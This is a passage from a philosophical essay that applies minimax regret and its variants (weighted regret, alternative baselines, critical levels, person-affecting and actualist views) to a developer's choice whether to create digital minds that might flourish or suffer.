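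An endless list of states can cause the same problem even when the developer can only create a hundred minds or none. If neither the gains nor the losses from creating have an upper limit across the states, both options have infinite regret. If only the gains are unlimited, the rule favours creating, however high the limit on losses, and if only the losses are unlimited, it favours abstaining. So the developer needs a credible limit on at least one side for the rule to favour an option, and on both sides to compare finite regrets.

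### Two scenarios out of nineteen

Anderson and Zachary studied how many states, which they call scenarios, can matter when there are more than two options. If the options vary along $n$ dimensions, some set of at most $n+1$ scenarios gives the same choice as the full list. The share of the hundred minds to create is a single dimension, so at most two scenarios determine it. If the list contains both −20,000 and 50,000, and welfare is proportional to the share, the developer creates 50,000/70,000 of the minds. That is again 71 percent, and removing the original two states would not change it. If the list contains −20,000 but not 50,000, the share is 100/20,100, or half a mind. In whole numbers the developer creates none, because creating even one mind could bring a regret of 200.

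The result has three conditions.

- The options must form a convex set, which means that anything between two available options is also available.
- Any options whose regret in a given scenario stays within some limit must form a convex set too.
- Each selection of scenarios must have a single best choice.

The second condition can fail in realistic cases. Suppose the developer chooses both how many minds to run and how fast to run them, and total suffering is the product of the two. Total suffering is then zero if the developer chooses zero minds at full speed or very many minds at zero speed, but not if it chooses half that many minds at half speed.

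The first condition fails when a planner must either accept or reject each of several separate projects. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three projects and five scenarios in which the rule rejects all three. Removing any one scenario makes the rule approve at least one project, and the selection is different for each scenario removed. More scenarios affect the choice here than the formula for continuous choices would allow, but the choice is no less fragile.

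Anderson and Zachary take their real case from Britain, where the electricity system operator recommends each year how much generating capacity to secure. The 2015 report considered 19 scenarios for the winter of 2019–20, made up of five main ones and 14 variations, such as a harsher winter. The operator used minimax regret to balance the cost of new capacity against the cost of blackouts, and arrived at 47.8 gigawatts. Anderson and Zachary found that two extreme variations determined this figure. The other 17 scenarios could have changed without affecting it, as long as none became more extreme than those two. They argue that in such cases planners avoid arbitrary probabilities only by making "a similarly arbitrary choice of a very small number of specific scenarios".

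They suggest limiting how likely an extreme scenario can be compared with the ordinary scenario it exaggerates. The planner then takes the worst expected regret over all the probabilities that respect the limit. This helps less with the hundred minds than one might hope. Let the −20,000 state be at most $r$ times as likely as the −40 state. The worst expected regret of creating is

$$\frac{40+20{,}000\,r}{1+r}$$

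and that of abstaining is still 100. It isn't enough to say that extreme suffering is no likelier than ordinary suffering, because at $r=1$ the regret of creating is 10,020. The rule favours creating only if extreme suffering is more than about 330 times less likely.

British planners still use the method but are moving away from it. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026) supports adding a margin of 0.4 gigawatts to one of this year's results, partly because the list of scenarios has become sparser. The panel wants the operator to use probability distributions for anything it can estimate statistically, such as weather and demand, and to keep scenarios for distinct structural changes. It also warns that 34 years of weather records may be too few to model the largest risks.

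### Whether one state's regret can be set against another's

Minimax regret assumes that a regret of 100 in one state outweighs a regret of 40 in another. The usual justification is a set of axioms that only this rule satisfies, like those the mathematician John Milnor published in 1954. One of them, symmetry, is that the ranking of options should not depend on how the states are labeled.

Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, point out that symmetry applies only between states in which the same payoffs are possible. They give the example of a firm that would earn less in any recession than in any boom, so swapping the two labels would describe something impossible. Besides minimax regret, the axioms then permit a rule that ignores all the bad states and one that ignores all the good ones. The axioms single out minimax regret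 only if the ranges of possible payoffs overlap at more than a single value.

The example of the hundred minds, which Puppe and Schlag do not consider, has that defect. Payoffs run from 0 to 100 if the minds would flourish and from −40 to 0 if they would suffer, so the ranges share only the value 0. If no other payoffs are possible, a developer can consider only the flourishing state and create the minds, or consider only the suffering state and abstain, without violating any of the axioms.

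This is probably not a serious problem in practice. The axioms concern every payoff that could occur in a state, including payoffs from options not on this menu. If existing people could be slightly better or slightly worse off in either state, the ranges overlap and the argument for minimax regret holds. But the overlap only supports the way the rule compares regrets, and doesn't help anyone decide which states belong on the list.

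### Giving the states weights

Halpern and Leung offer the most developed repair. Instead of a list of states, the chooser has a set $P$ of probability distributions over states, and each distribution $\pi$ carries a weight $\alpha_\pi$ between 0 and 1. At least one has a weight of 1. The chooser works out the expected regret of an option under each distribution, multiplies it by the weight, and picks the option whose largest weighted result is smallest:

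$$\min_{c\in C}\ \max_{\pi\in P}\ \alpha_\pi\sum_{s\in S}\pi(s)\,r(c,s)$$

Here $r(c,s)$ is the regret of option $c$ in state $s$. If the set contains every possible distribution and all the weights are 1, the rule is ordinary minimax regret. If the set contains a single distribution, the rule is the same as maximising expected value.

For the hundred minds, suppose each distribution is certain of one state, so that each state in effect has a weight. If the −20,000 state has weight $w$ and the original two states have weight 1, the largest weighted regret is 100 for abstaining and the greater of 40 and $20{,}000w$ for creating. The verdict returns to creating when $w$ is below 0.005.

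Weights also deal with the complaint that a developer who is almost certain the systems are empty should not create them. If the state with the −15 has a weight of 1 and each of the original two has a weight of $w$, the largest weighted regret is the greater of 15 and $40w$ for creating, and $100w$ for abstaining. The rule therefore favours abstaining when $w$ is less than 0.15.

### Where the weights come from

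Halpern and Leung explain their method with a robot that falls down stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. Either one or ten cupcakes are broken, and the client will accept one but not ten. Carrying on is worth 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are. Going back for new cupcakes is worth 0 in both cases. Opening the box to check first is worth 5,001 if one is broken and −4,999 if ten are. Under minimax regret, checking is the best choice because its largest regret is 4,999, compared with 10,000 for each of the other options.

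Now a passer-by reports that the first 100 cakes are intact. This is more probable if one cake is broken (0.9) than if ten are (about 0.35). Halpern and Leung give a weight of 1 to the hypothesis that best fits the report, and give the other a weight equal to the ratio of the two probabilities, about 0.39. The weighted regret of carrying on falls to about 3,900, below that of checking, so the robot should now carry on. Without weights, both hypotheses would still count fully even if the passer-by had reported that 990 cakes were intact.

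This method uses the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, but not the probability of the hypothesis itself. A developer could use it to reduce the weight of the −20,000 state. The evidence would have to be more than 200 times as probable if the minds flourish as it would be if they suffer extremely. Eight independent signs would be enough if each were twice as probable under flourishing as under extreme suffering.

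It is hard to see where those signs would come from. The robot can calculate its probabilities by counting cakes, but nobody knows how often an extremely unhappy digital mind would produce cheerful text. A thousand cheerful conversations also wouldn't be a thousand independent signs if one round of training produced them all. Halpern and Leung add that their method is appropriate only when the observations come from a stable source, and not when, say, somebody tosses a different coin each time. A company that replaces its models every few months is closer to the second case.

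When there is no such evidence, the weights are a matter of judgement. Halpern (2013) says in *Weighted regret-based likelihood* that they can generally be viewed as subjective, just like probabilities, but he sees a difference in how people use them. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias and spreads probability evenly over the possible biases gives heads a one-half chance, and so acts just like someone who knows the coin is fair. With weights, the ignorant person can instead give every bias a weight of 1 and keep guarding against the worst case.

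Weighting also requires less than a full set of probabilities. The weights need not add up to 1, and only those on the extreme states need to be chosen carefully. If the list includes both −20,000 and 50,000, the rule favours creating as long as the weight on the good extreme is more than two-fifths of the weight on the bad one and neither is negligible. A developer could defend those relative weights without claiming to know the probability of either state.

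When only the bad extreme is on the list, though, the developer has to decide whether its weight is above or below half a percent, and any reason for either answer is also a reason to think extreme suffering more or less likely. This is very close to the probability judgement that minimax regret was supposed to avoid. Someone who maximises expected value and thinks the original two states equally likely faces a similar threshold, at a probability of about 0.15 percent.

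Adding probabilities would not remove the influence of extreme cases either. If the −20,000 state has a probability of 1 percent, it takes 200 off the expected value of creating, more than the original two states could ever add. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) describe the same problem for a chooser who is unsure which moral theory is right. In their example, a theory with a credence of 1 percent decides what a firefighting robot does, because that theory's scores are in the thousands and the rival theory's are −1 and −2. They regard maximin as worse still, since it ignores credences altogether. Unweighted minimax regret has the same fault, whereas under expected value the −20,000 state at least stops affecting the choice once its probability is low enough.

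## What is the loss measured against?

An option's regret in each state is its shortfall from the best result available in that state. A developer who measures from a different baseline can reach a different verdict, even with the same payoffs and the same list of states.

Suppose the developer has a third option, which is to create thirty minds and monitor them closely. If the minds flourish, their total welfare is 30. If they suffer, the developer notices early and stops, so the total is −5 instead of the −12 it would be without monitoring.

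| Payoff | Minds would flourish | Minds would suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Create all hundred | 100 | −40 |
| Create on a small scale | 30 | −5 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |

### Five baselines

An option's loss is how far it falls short of the best available result, which is 100 if the minds would flourish and 0 if they would suffer. Creating all hundred loses 0 in the first case and 40 in the second, creating on a small scale loses 70 and 5, and abstaining loses 100 and 0. The largest losses are 40, 70 and 100, so a developer who minimizes the largest loss creates all hundred.

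The status quo, in which no digital minds exist, can also serve as the baseline. Its payoff is 0 in both states. Measured against it, creating all hundred can lose 40, creating on a small scale can lose 5, and abstaining cannot lose anything, so the developer abstains.

In *Maximin Safety*, Gulko and Leung (2018) compare each option's result with the worst one available instead of the best, and pick the option whose smallest margin above the worst is greatest. They illustrate this with hunters fleeing a bear, each of whom only has to outrun one of the others. Here the worst available results in the two cases are 0 and −40. Creating all hundred gives margins of 100 and 0, creating on a small scale 30 and 35, and abstaining 0 and 40. The smallest margins are 0, 30 and 0, so the developer creates on a small scale.

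Anderson and Zachary also consider measuring loss from the mean or median of the options' results, which suits a planner whom others will later judge against a typical choice. The mean result is 43.3 if the minds would flourish and −15 if they would suffer. Creating all hundred falls 25 below the mean if they would suffer. If they would flourish, small-scale creation falls 13.3 below the mean and abstaining falls 43.3 below it. The median results are 30 and −5, which are the payoffs of small-scale creation, so that option never falls short of the median. Creating all hundred can fall short by 35 and abstaining by 30. Small-scale creation therefore has the smallest maximum loss on both measures.

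Gulko and Leung point out that a single formula covers all these rules. If $t(s)$ is the baseline in state $s$, the chooser picks

$$\max_{c\in C}\ \min_{s\in S}\ \big[w(c,s)-t(s)\big]$$

With two states, only the gap between the two baselines matters, since raising both by the same amount lowers every option's score equally. Let the baseline be 0 if the minds would suffer and $D$ if they would flourish. The worst score is then $-D$ for abstaining (when $D$ is above zero), the lower of $30-D$ and $-5$ for small-scale creation, and the lower of $100-D$ and $-40$ for creating all hundred. Abstaining has the highest worst score when $D$ is below 5, small-scale creation when $D$ is between 5 and 70, and creating all hundred when $D$ is above 70.

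| Baseline | If they would flourish | If they would suffer | Gap $D$ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 0 | 0 | Abstain |
| Median option | 30 | −5 | 35 | Small scale |
| Worst available | 0 | −40 | 40 | Small scale |
| Mean of the options | 43.3 | −15 | 58.3 | Small scale |
| Best available | 100 | 0 | 100 | Create all hundred |

The gap is how much more the developer ought to achieve in a world where the minds would flourish than in one where they would suffer. Someone who maximises expected value doesn't need to decide its size, because subtracting the same baseline from every option in a state lowers every option's expected value by the same amount.

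Three baselines favour small-scale creation, but they are not independent arguments for it. The median baseline would favour any option that came second in both states, however poor it was. If the small scale had values of 1 and −39.9, it would still be the median and still win. When height above the worst result is the measure and the only options are "create" and "abstain", they tie, because each is the worst option in one state and so has a smallest height of zero. Adding the small scale breaks the tie, partly because it scores 35 in the suffering state for being less bad than creating all hundred minds. Comparing with the worst result makes sense for the hunters, since the bear catches whoever is slowest. It is harder to see why minds that suffer are better off because the developer could have made more of them suffer.

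Gulko and Leung defend maximin safety formally by showing that it satisfies the same axioms as minimax regret, except the one about which unchosen options may influence a choice. They conclude that the two rules are about equally reasonable. That may be right for choices in general, but the axioms give no reason to use the worst option as the standard when choosing whether to create digital minds.

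"Mean regret" also has a second meaning. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), which ranks climate policies under rival models, uses it for the average of a policy's ordinary regrets. Its rankings by average regret and by largest regret gave similar results through 2050 but then differed on when emissions should turn net negative. For the digital minds, the average of the ordinary regrets over the two states is 20 for creating all hundred, 37.5 for the small scale and 50 for abstaining. This measure favours creating all hundred, whereas mean regret measured from the average option favours the small scale.

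### Best available to whom?

Even the ordinary baseline leaves open which options count when setting the best result. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) allows these to differ from the options the chooser has. Suppose some ideal engineer could build a hundred minds that would flourish in either state, but this developer does not know how. If the ideal design counts, the best result is 100 in both states. The largest regret is then 140 for creating all hundred, 105 for the small scale and 100 for abstaining, so the developer abstains.

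The higher standard for flourishing has led to fewer minds because the ideal design raises the standard in the suffering state too, which closes the gap between the two baselines. The developer has to compare its choice with what it could actually have done, but that is unclear when it lacks a skill that more research might supply.

### Exempting the default

*Choice overload and asymmetric regret* (Buturak and Evren, 2017) describes a chooser who never expects to regret the default, the option that takes effect if she doesn't pick another. The default has a fixed value. She values every other option at its expected payoff minus a penalty for regret, which she works out by comparing that option only with the other non-default options.

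In their example, a shopper chooses between two unfamiliar jams. She is equally likely to prefer rose, with rose worth 5 to her and hibiscus 1, or the reverse. Buying nothing is worth 0. If the shop stocks only one jam, its expected value is 3 and she buys it. If the shop stocks both, whichever she buys has an even chance of being worth 4 less than the other. She counts regret double, so the expected penalty is 4, each jam is worth −1, and she buys neither.

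Buturak and Evren do not discuss digital minds, but their model applies here if the two states are equally likely, abstaining is the default and the developer counts regret double. Creating all hundred minds has an expected payoff of 30 and the small scale 12.5, so the developer would accept either if it were the only way to create minds. When both are available, creating all hundred does 35 worse than the small scale in one state, and the small scale does 70 worse in the other. Each state has a probability of one half and regret counts double, so the penalties are 35 and 70. Subtracting them from the expected payoffs leaves −5 and −57.5, so adding the more careful small-scale option leads the developer to abstain.

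Buturak and Evren model how people behave, and they treat the result as a bias toward the default. Using the model as advice would require a reason to exempt the default from regret, because the exemption can decide the choice by itself. If abstaining never has any regret and both ways of creating minds have some, minimax regret favors abstaining however much flourishing is at stake. This holds without assigning any probabilities.

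It also matters which option is the default. Suppose a company's automated system will launch the hundred minds on Monday unless somebody cancels the launch. A developer who takes the launch as the baseline loses nothing by letting it go ahead, at most 70 by scaling it down and at most 100 by cancelling it. The payoffs are the same as before, but the verdict is reversed. Whenever the baseline is itself an option, that option wins unless another does at least as well in every state.

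### A price for mistaken action

Weighting the two kinds of mistake differently is a middle way between treating all losses alike and exempting the status quo altogether. Tetenov's *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria* studies a planner choosing between an existing treatment and a new one. The planner multiplies the regret of wrongly adopting the new treatment by a number $K$ and leaves the regret of wrongly rejecting it unchanged. Ordinary minimax regret is the case where $K$ is 1. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) uses the same weighting to decide when a researcher should pay for follow-up evidence.

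If the developer must create all hundred minds or none, the regret of creating becomes $40K$ and that of abstaining stays at 100, so the developer abstains once $K$ exceeds 2.5. If the developer can also create on a small scale, it creates all hundred when $K$ is below 1.75, creates on a small scale when $K$ is between 1.75 and 20, and abstains when $K$ is above 20.

Researchers use much heavier weights than these without noticing. *Producing Policy Recommendations* reports that adopting a treatment only when it passes a conventional one-sided test at the 5 percent level is equivalent to using a $K$ of about 102 when estimates are normally distributed. A 1 percent test is equivalent to about 970. With a weight of 102, a developer who had to create all hundred minds or none would create them only if the possible flourishing were more than 102 times the possible suffering. Few people would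 defend such a figure if they had to state it openly, as they must when they write down $K$.

### Why a missed benefit might count in full

The case for the ordinary baseline is that a benefit forgone is as bad as a harm of the same size. Manski supports something close to this with a medical example in *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019). Patients with a usually terminal cancer live one year on average with the existing treatment, and would average either a third of a year or five years with a new one. A conventional test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly adopting the new treatment, which would lose patients two-thirds of a year, and a 20 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it, which would lose them four years. The expected losses are 1/30 and 4/5 of a year. Swapping the two error rates changes them to 2/15 and 1/5, so the largest expected loss falls from 4/5 to 1/5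 of a year.

It is hard to see how a doctor could defend the conventional test here. A patient who dies four years early because the hospital kept the old treatment has lost those years just as much as if the hospital had taken them away.

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, cite an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which people's sense of what counts as a loss depended on wording. Participants imagined a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. In one group, 72 percent preferred a program that would save 200 people for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. Another group chose between the same programs, described as 400 certain deaths or a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths, and 78 percent preferred the gamble. The first wording invites people to measure outcomes against everybody dying, and the second against nobody dying. The experiment doesn't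 show which baseline is correct, but it is a reason to distrust a strong feeling that one is obvious.

The best reply is that Manski's patients and the 600 people exist whatever is decided, so each of them can lose something from a wrong decision. The hundred minds exist only if the developer creates them, and whether beings who never exist can lose anything is a separate question. Someone can accept everything about the cancer case and still count the flourishing that never happens as zero loss. The analogy therefore supports counting missed benefits to beings who will exist anyway, but a totalist also needs to count missed benefits to beings who will never exist.

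### Whether the present state has special standing

A defender of the status quo baseline might say that people know the present world and can live with it, while any departure from it needs a justification. Bostrom and Ord think preferences for the status quo are often a bias. They cite a survey of California electricity customers. Among those with reliable service, 60.2 percent preferred to keep it and 5.7 percent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In the second group, 58.3 percent preferred their own service and 5.8 percent preferred the reliable one.

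To detect the bias, they propose asking anyone who thinks it would be bad to raise some quantity whether it would also be bad to lower it. Anyone who says yes needs to explain why the present level happens to be the best one, since only a few levels out of a wide range can be. They apply this test to human intelligence, since opponents of enhancing it rarely want people to be less intelligent.

The test does not transfer neatly to digital minds because, if none exist today, their number cannot go down. One could instead apply it to the number of happy beings of every kind. Someone who thinks it would be a loss if fewer happy children were born, even with no effect on anyone else, but no gain if more happy digital minds came into existence, would then need to explain the difference. A person-affecting view passes easily, because on that view neither change matters in itself. But that answer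 depends on a view about which beings count, and it gives the status quo no special standing.

Bostrom and Ord anticipate this answer and reply that existing people would benefit from a more intelligent younger generation, for instance by getting better care in old age. That reply doesn't apply here, because creating the minds in this example is assumed to affect nobody else.

They also discuss risk as a reason to leave things alone, and say that uncertainty favours the status quo only if expected losses exceed expected gains. A developer without probabilities cannot compare the two, so this answer doesn't help either side much.

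Monday's launch is a more useful test. A developer who would decline to create the minds but would let an automatic launch run is giving weight to whatever is already under way, whereas one who would also cancel the launch consistently favours a world without them. Bostrom and Ord have a similar case, in which a poison in the water lowers everybody's intelligence and a gene therapy restores it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which would leave people more intelligent than before, and hardly anyone would add more poison to keep things as they are.

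### Answering only for what one brings about

Another defence of abstaining relies on the difference between doing harm and allowing it, rather than on the status quo. *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023) describes the common belief that there is stronger reason not to do harm than not to allow it. A developer who creates miserable minds has caused their misery, whereas one who abstains has caused no harm and, on this view, has no loss to answer for.

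The forum post *deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* explains two versions of the idea. The first distinguishes doing harm from allowing it, which is why it seems wrong to take one person's organs to save three others but permissible to let one person drown to save three. The second compares harms with benefits, so killing one person to save three is wrong because the benefit is too small relative to the harm, while killing one to save billions may be permissible.

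The second version amounts to a large $K$ rather than an exemption. If killing one to save three is wrong, harm must count more than three times as much as benefit. Possible flourishing in the example is only 2.5 times possible suffering, so a developer who weighs harm that heavily would not create all hundred minds if the alternative were to create none. If the small scale is also an option, the same weight favours it. The comparison is rough because killing one to save three sacrifices one person for others, whereas here the same hundred minds would either all flourish or all suffer.

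MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, give a different argument against the constraint on doing harm. Almost anything a person does has many indirect long-run effects, some harmful and some beneficial, and we have no more reason to expect mostly benefits than mostly harms. If harms count for more than benefits, each action looks bad on balance, and people should do as little as possible with their lives. Hardly anybody accepts that conclusion. MacAskill and Mogensen think the most promising response is to accept, in practice, a very demanding duty to do good, focused on the long term.

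The argument also applies to a developer that abstains. The company will use its staff and computers for something else, which will eventually cause harm too. This is a serious problem for anyone who sets the baseline at zero because they think abstaining causes nothing. A defender could limit the constraint to direct and foreseeable harm, and running suffering minds on one's own computers is about as direct as harm can be. The limited constraint is still a reason to set $K$ above 1, but it does not show that flourishing the developer could have brought about counts for nothing.

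### Moving the zero of the welfare scale

All the baselines so far apply equally to every option within a state. But moving the zero of the welfare scale changes the value of each mind the developer creates and leaves the value of abstaining the same. Greaves notes in *Population axiology* that totalism is well defined only once somebody has fixed a zero, usually the threshold at which a life becomes worth living. Critical-level theories subtract a constant from each new life's welfare, so a new life adds value only if its welfare is above that constant.

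Call the critical level $c$, on the scale where a flourishing mind has a welfare of 1. A hundred flourishing minds are then worth $100(1-c)$, and a hundred suffering minds cost $100(0.4+c)$. With only "create" and "abstain" on the menu, minimax regret favours creating if

$$100(1-c)>100(0.4+c)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c<0.3$$

The critical level counts twice, like the cost to existing people in the earlier example, which reversed the verdict at 30.

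| Critical level | Value if they flourish | Cost if they suffer | All or none | If any share is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | Create | 71% |
| 0.1 | 90 | 50 | Create | 64% |
| 0.3 | 70 | 70 | Either | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 90 | Abstain | 36% |

The small-scale option, creating thirty minds, has payoffs of $30-30c$ and $-5-30c$, and it changes the thresholds. The developer now creates all hundred only if $c$ is below about 0.18, creates thirty if $c$ is between about 0.18 and 0.73, and abstains if $c$ is higher.

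The main reason to accept a positive critical level is to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any world, however good, there is a better one in which no life is more than barely worth living. This is a practical problem for digital minds because copying them takes few resources. Under totalism, 101,000 minds with a welfare of 0.001 each are better than a hundred with a welfare of 1. If the critical level $c$ is 0.3, the hundred minds are worth 70 and the 101,000 are worth about −30,200.

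But at the same level, creating a mind with a welfare of 0.2 makes the world worse by 0.1 even if nobody else is affected, although that mind has a life worth living. Creating ten such minds is worse than creating one suffering mind at −0.4, since the totals are −1 and −0.7. Greaves calls this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion. It becomes more disturbing as the critical level rises. If the level is low, the Repugnant Conclusion returns in a weaker form, since a large enough population just above the critical level is better than any other. Greaves describes this as a dilemma for the theory.

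A developer who rejects critical levels still has to estimate the zero point of welfare, where a digital mind's life becomes worth living. If that point is 0.3 higher than the developer supposed, a flourishing mind's true welfare is 0.7 and a suffering mind's is −0.7. The table's third row then applies to a plain totalist, and any larger error changes the all-or-none verdict from creating to abstaining.

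## Do beings who are never created count as losing anything?

A mistake about the zero point changes the value assigned to each new life. Person-affecting views instead exclude some new lives from the total, and the verdict on creating digital minds depends on which lives they exclude.

This is easiest to see if existing people also have a stake in the choice. Suppose the hundred minds would do useful work that makes existing people better off by 10 in total, whether the minds flourish or suffer. Abstaining is still worth 0 in both states.

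### Three ways to count

| Whose welfare counts | Creating, if they flourish | Creating, if they suffer | Largest regret of creating | Largest regret of abstaining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's (totalism) | 110 | −30 | 30 | 110 | Create |
| Only that of people who exist whatever the developer does | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | Create |
| That of those people, and of new minds that suffer | 10 | −30 | 30 | 10 | Abstain |

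The totalist's payoffs are the earlier ones with 10 added, and the totalist still creates the minds.

Someone who counts only the people who will exist in any case ignores the minds, happy or miserable. Creating them is then worth 10 in both states and has no regret, even if the suffering were a thousand times worse. If creating them instead made existing people worse off by 10, perhaps through the electricity used, creating would have a regret of 10 and abstaining none, so the developer would abstain however happy the minds might be.

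The bottom row counts bad new lives but not good ones, which matches the procreation asymmetry, the claim that it is wrong to create a miserable life but not wrong to decline to create a happy one. Under this approach, creating has a regret of 30 and abstaining has a regret of 10, so the developer abstains.

If the developer leaves out both the good and the bad lives that uncreated minds would have had, the choice depends only on the effect on existing people. Leaving lives out favours abstaining only if the developer excludes the good ones but still counts the bad ones.

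On the one-sided count, only a benefit to existing people can justify creating the minds, so the size of $V$ doesn't matter. If the benefit is $G$, the regret is $G$ for abstaining and $40-G$ for creating them, so the developer creates the minds only if $G$ is more than 20. If the developer can create any share of the minds and the benefit is proportional to that share, they create 25 percent on the one-sided count and about 79 percent under totalism.

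A real batch of minds would probably be mixed. If 95 flourished and five suffered, a totalist would put their welfare at 93 and a strictly one-sided count would put it at −2, which seems harsh given the 95 good lives. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* sorts such views partly by how they treat cases like this. "Very hard" views forbid creating good lives if doing so also creates any bad ones or harms anyone who would exist anyway. "Hard" views let enough good new lives make up for bad new ones, but not for harm to existing people, while "soft" views allow both. None of these views normally requires creating the happy beings. In a regret table, a hard or soft view could count good new lives only until they cancel the bad ones, which would put this batch at 0.

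### Reasons for leaving them out

Jan Narveson gave the best-known statement of the idea in 1973, when he wrote that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Greaves turns the slogan into the principle that adding a person without affecting anyone else makes things neither better nor worse. If adding a happy person did improve the world, there would presumably be some moral reason to have children who would be happy. The principle appeals to the many people who reject even a weak, easily overridden reason of this kind.

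It is less clear how widespread this intuition is. *The Parent Trap* (Campbell and Kaczmarek 2025) mentions an experiment by Dean Spears in which most participants reported intuitions contrary to the asymmetry, and a reply by Jonas Aaron that the experiment did not properly test the asymmetry.

A more theoretical reason to answer no is that a being who is never created isn't there to lose anything. Thornley explains that many person-affecting views start from two claims. The first is that one outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for somebody. The second is that existing can't be better for a person than not existing. If it were, not existing would be worse for that person, and it is hard to see how anything could be worse for someone who doesn't exist.

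A totalist can accept the second claim. The regret of 100 in the original example is a difference between two outcomes, and nobody has to have suffered it. Some philosophers have tried to show that uncreated beings do lose something. Ingmar Persson, for instance, argues that non-existence is worse for merely possible persons than a good life. In *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*, Bykvist and Campbell (2020) find his argument invalid, and still doubtful once repaired. But they think people can make sense of duties about procreation without it. The dispute with totalism is therefore over whether something can be better without being better for anybody.

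That claim also leads to a conclusion few people will accept. If existing can't be better for someone than not existing, the same reasoning suggests that it can't be worse either, so creating a miserable being is no worse than creating nobody. Together, the two claims support the middle row of the table, where the developer creates a hundred minds for a benefit of 10 without asking whether they will suffer. Thornley gives the case of Nikita, who makes existing people slightly worse off to prevent a huge number of awful lives. This seems right, but it would be wrong if the welfare of extra people didn't matter at all.

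So a defender of the asymmetry needs a reason to treat miserable and happy lives differently. The usual reason, which Pummer describes in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, is that a person created with a miserable life has a point of view from which there is something to be said against the choice, while a happy person who is never created has no point of view at all.

### Counting only actual beings

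Actualism holds that only the interests of beings who exist now or will exist matter morally, so beings who are never created have no interests that count. In *The Need for Merely Possible People*, Gustafsson (2024) traces a version of this view to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who wanted to respect the future interests of the unborn, but only of those who will in fact be born.

The asymmetry between creating a miserable being and declining to create a happy one arises because the choice determines whether the being is actual. Creating the miserable being makes an actual being worse off than it could have been, assuming that never existing would have been better for it, but declining to create the happy one does nothing to any actual being.

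In the example with the benefit of 10, a developer can judge each option by counting only the beings who would exist if the developer chose it. This is a version of the view that Campbell and Kaczmarek attribute to Caspar Hare. If the developer creates the minds, they count, and the regret is 0 if they flourish and 30 if they suffer. If the developer abstains, only existing people count, and they miss a benefit of 10 whether the minds would have flourished or suffered. The largest regret is therefore 30 for creating and 10 for abstaining, the same as on the one-sided count, although this calculation gives misery no more weight than happiness.

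One of these figures looks wrong, though. In the state where the minds would suffer, a developer who abstains still has a regret of 10, because creating a hundred miserable minds would have enriched existing people. The minds' misery doesn't count against that missed benefit because the minds don't exist.

Campbell and Kaczmarek build their main objection on this kind of result. In their example, Wilma can stay childless and have a welfare of 10. She can have a child with an inherited disease, whose life would be miserable, at −1, while Wilma would be at 12. Or she can take a cure before having the child, which leaves her at 2 and the child at 10. They test several actualist theories, including one by Jack Spencer, which says to minimise regret when no option is best from every relevant standpoint. An option's regret is how far it falls short of what would have been best for the people who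 exist if it is taken. This is related to the regret in the tables here but involves no uncertainty. Staying childless has a regret of 2, because Wilma would have been at 12 with the miserable child, whose misery does not count if the child never exists. Having the child without the cure has a regret of 1, because the two welfare levels add up to 11 and would have added up to 12 with the cure. Taking the cure has a regret of 0.

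The theory therefore requires Wilma to have the happy child, though this leaves her worse off by 8, just because she could have had a miserable one. A developer could face the same requirement. Suppose that minds made cheaply would suffer and bring in a profit, while minds made carefully would be happy and lose money, and that the minds would gain more from careful treatment than everyone else would lose. The developer must then create the happy minds at a loss. This is a strange result for a view whose attraction was that nobody has a duty to create happy beings.

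An actualist might reply that Wilma may give her own welfare extra weight. Campbell and Kaczmarek answer that the verdict seems just as wrong when a stranger makes the choice and Wilma is worse off as a result. They construct two actualist theories that avoid the problem, but both permit creating someone with an arbitrarily miserable life for the slightest benefit to the creator. Views based on each individual's complaints handle Wilma's case better, whatever their other problems.

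Actualism has a further problem when every option creates misery. Suppose the developer must create either a hundred minds at −0.4 or a hundred different minds at −0.8. On the simplest version, only the group the developer creates counts, so creating either group is wrong and creating the other would have been permissible. Daniel Cohen defends actualism by arguing that wrongness comes in degrees and that the developer should choose the option with the least expected wrongness. Spencer's fallback also favours the first group, since the regrets are 40 and 80. This advice is sensible, but a developer who follows it knows in advance that the choice will be wrong according to the theory.

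### What the exclusion can cost existing people

Gustafsson shows that if merely possible beings don't count, actual beings can end up worse off, though one would expect them to benefit. The argument uses choices made in steps, where the chooser can predict later choices but not control them.

One case is easy to adapt to digital minds, although Gustafsson does not discuss them. Without the minds, existing people have a welfare of 3. With them, either existing people have 4 and the minds have 1, or existing people have 2 and the minds have 5. Once the minds are certain to exist, their welfare counts, and the developer would choose the second division because its total is larger. A developer who foresees this and counts only actual beings does not create the minds, because existing people would have 2 instead of 3, even though the first division would have given them 4.

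A defender might not be much troubled by that, since the 4 would have come at the minds' expense. Another case is harder to excuse. Someone can either stop, leaving only Alice, with a welfare of 2, or go on to a second choice. The second choice is between a world where Alice has 1 and a new person, Bob, has 7, and a world where Alice is alone with 3. Bob's welfare would count at that point, so they would choose his world, with a total of 8 rather than 3. Foreseeing that, they stop, since 2 is better for Alice than 1. Alice ends up with 2 when she could have had 3. A totalist would go on and choose Bob's world. That is worse for Alice, but no available outcome with the same two people is better for either of them.

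One reply is that people should follow the best plan available to them, whether or not they expect to stick to it. On that rule the chooser ought to go on, and this case is no longer an objection. Gustafsson's article, in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2024), ends with a longer case in which the reply fails:

- Stopping at the first choice leaves Alice alone with 1.
- Stopping at the second gives Alice 2 and Bob −8.
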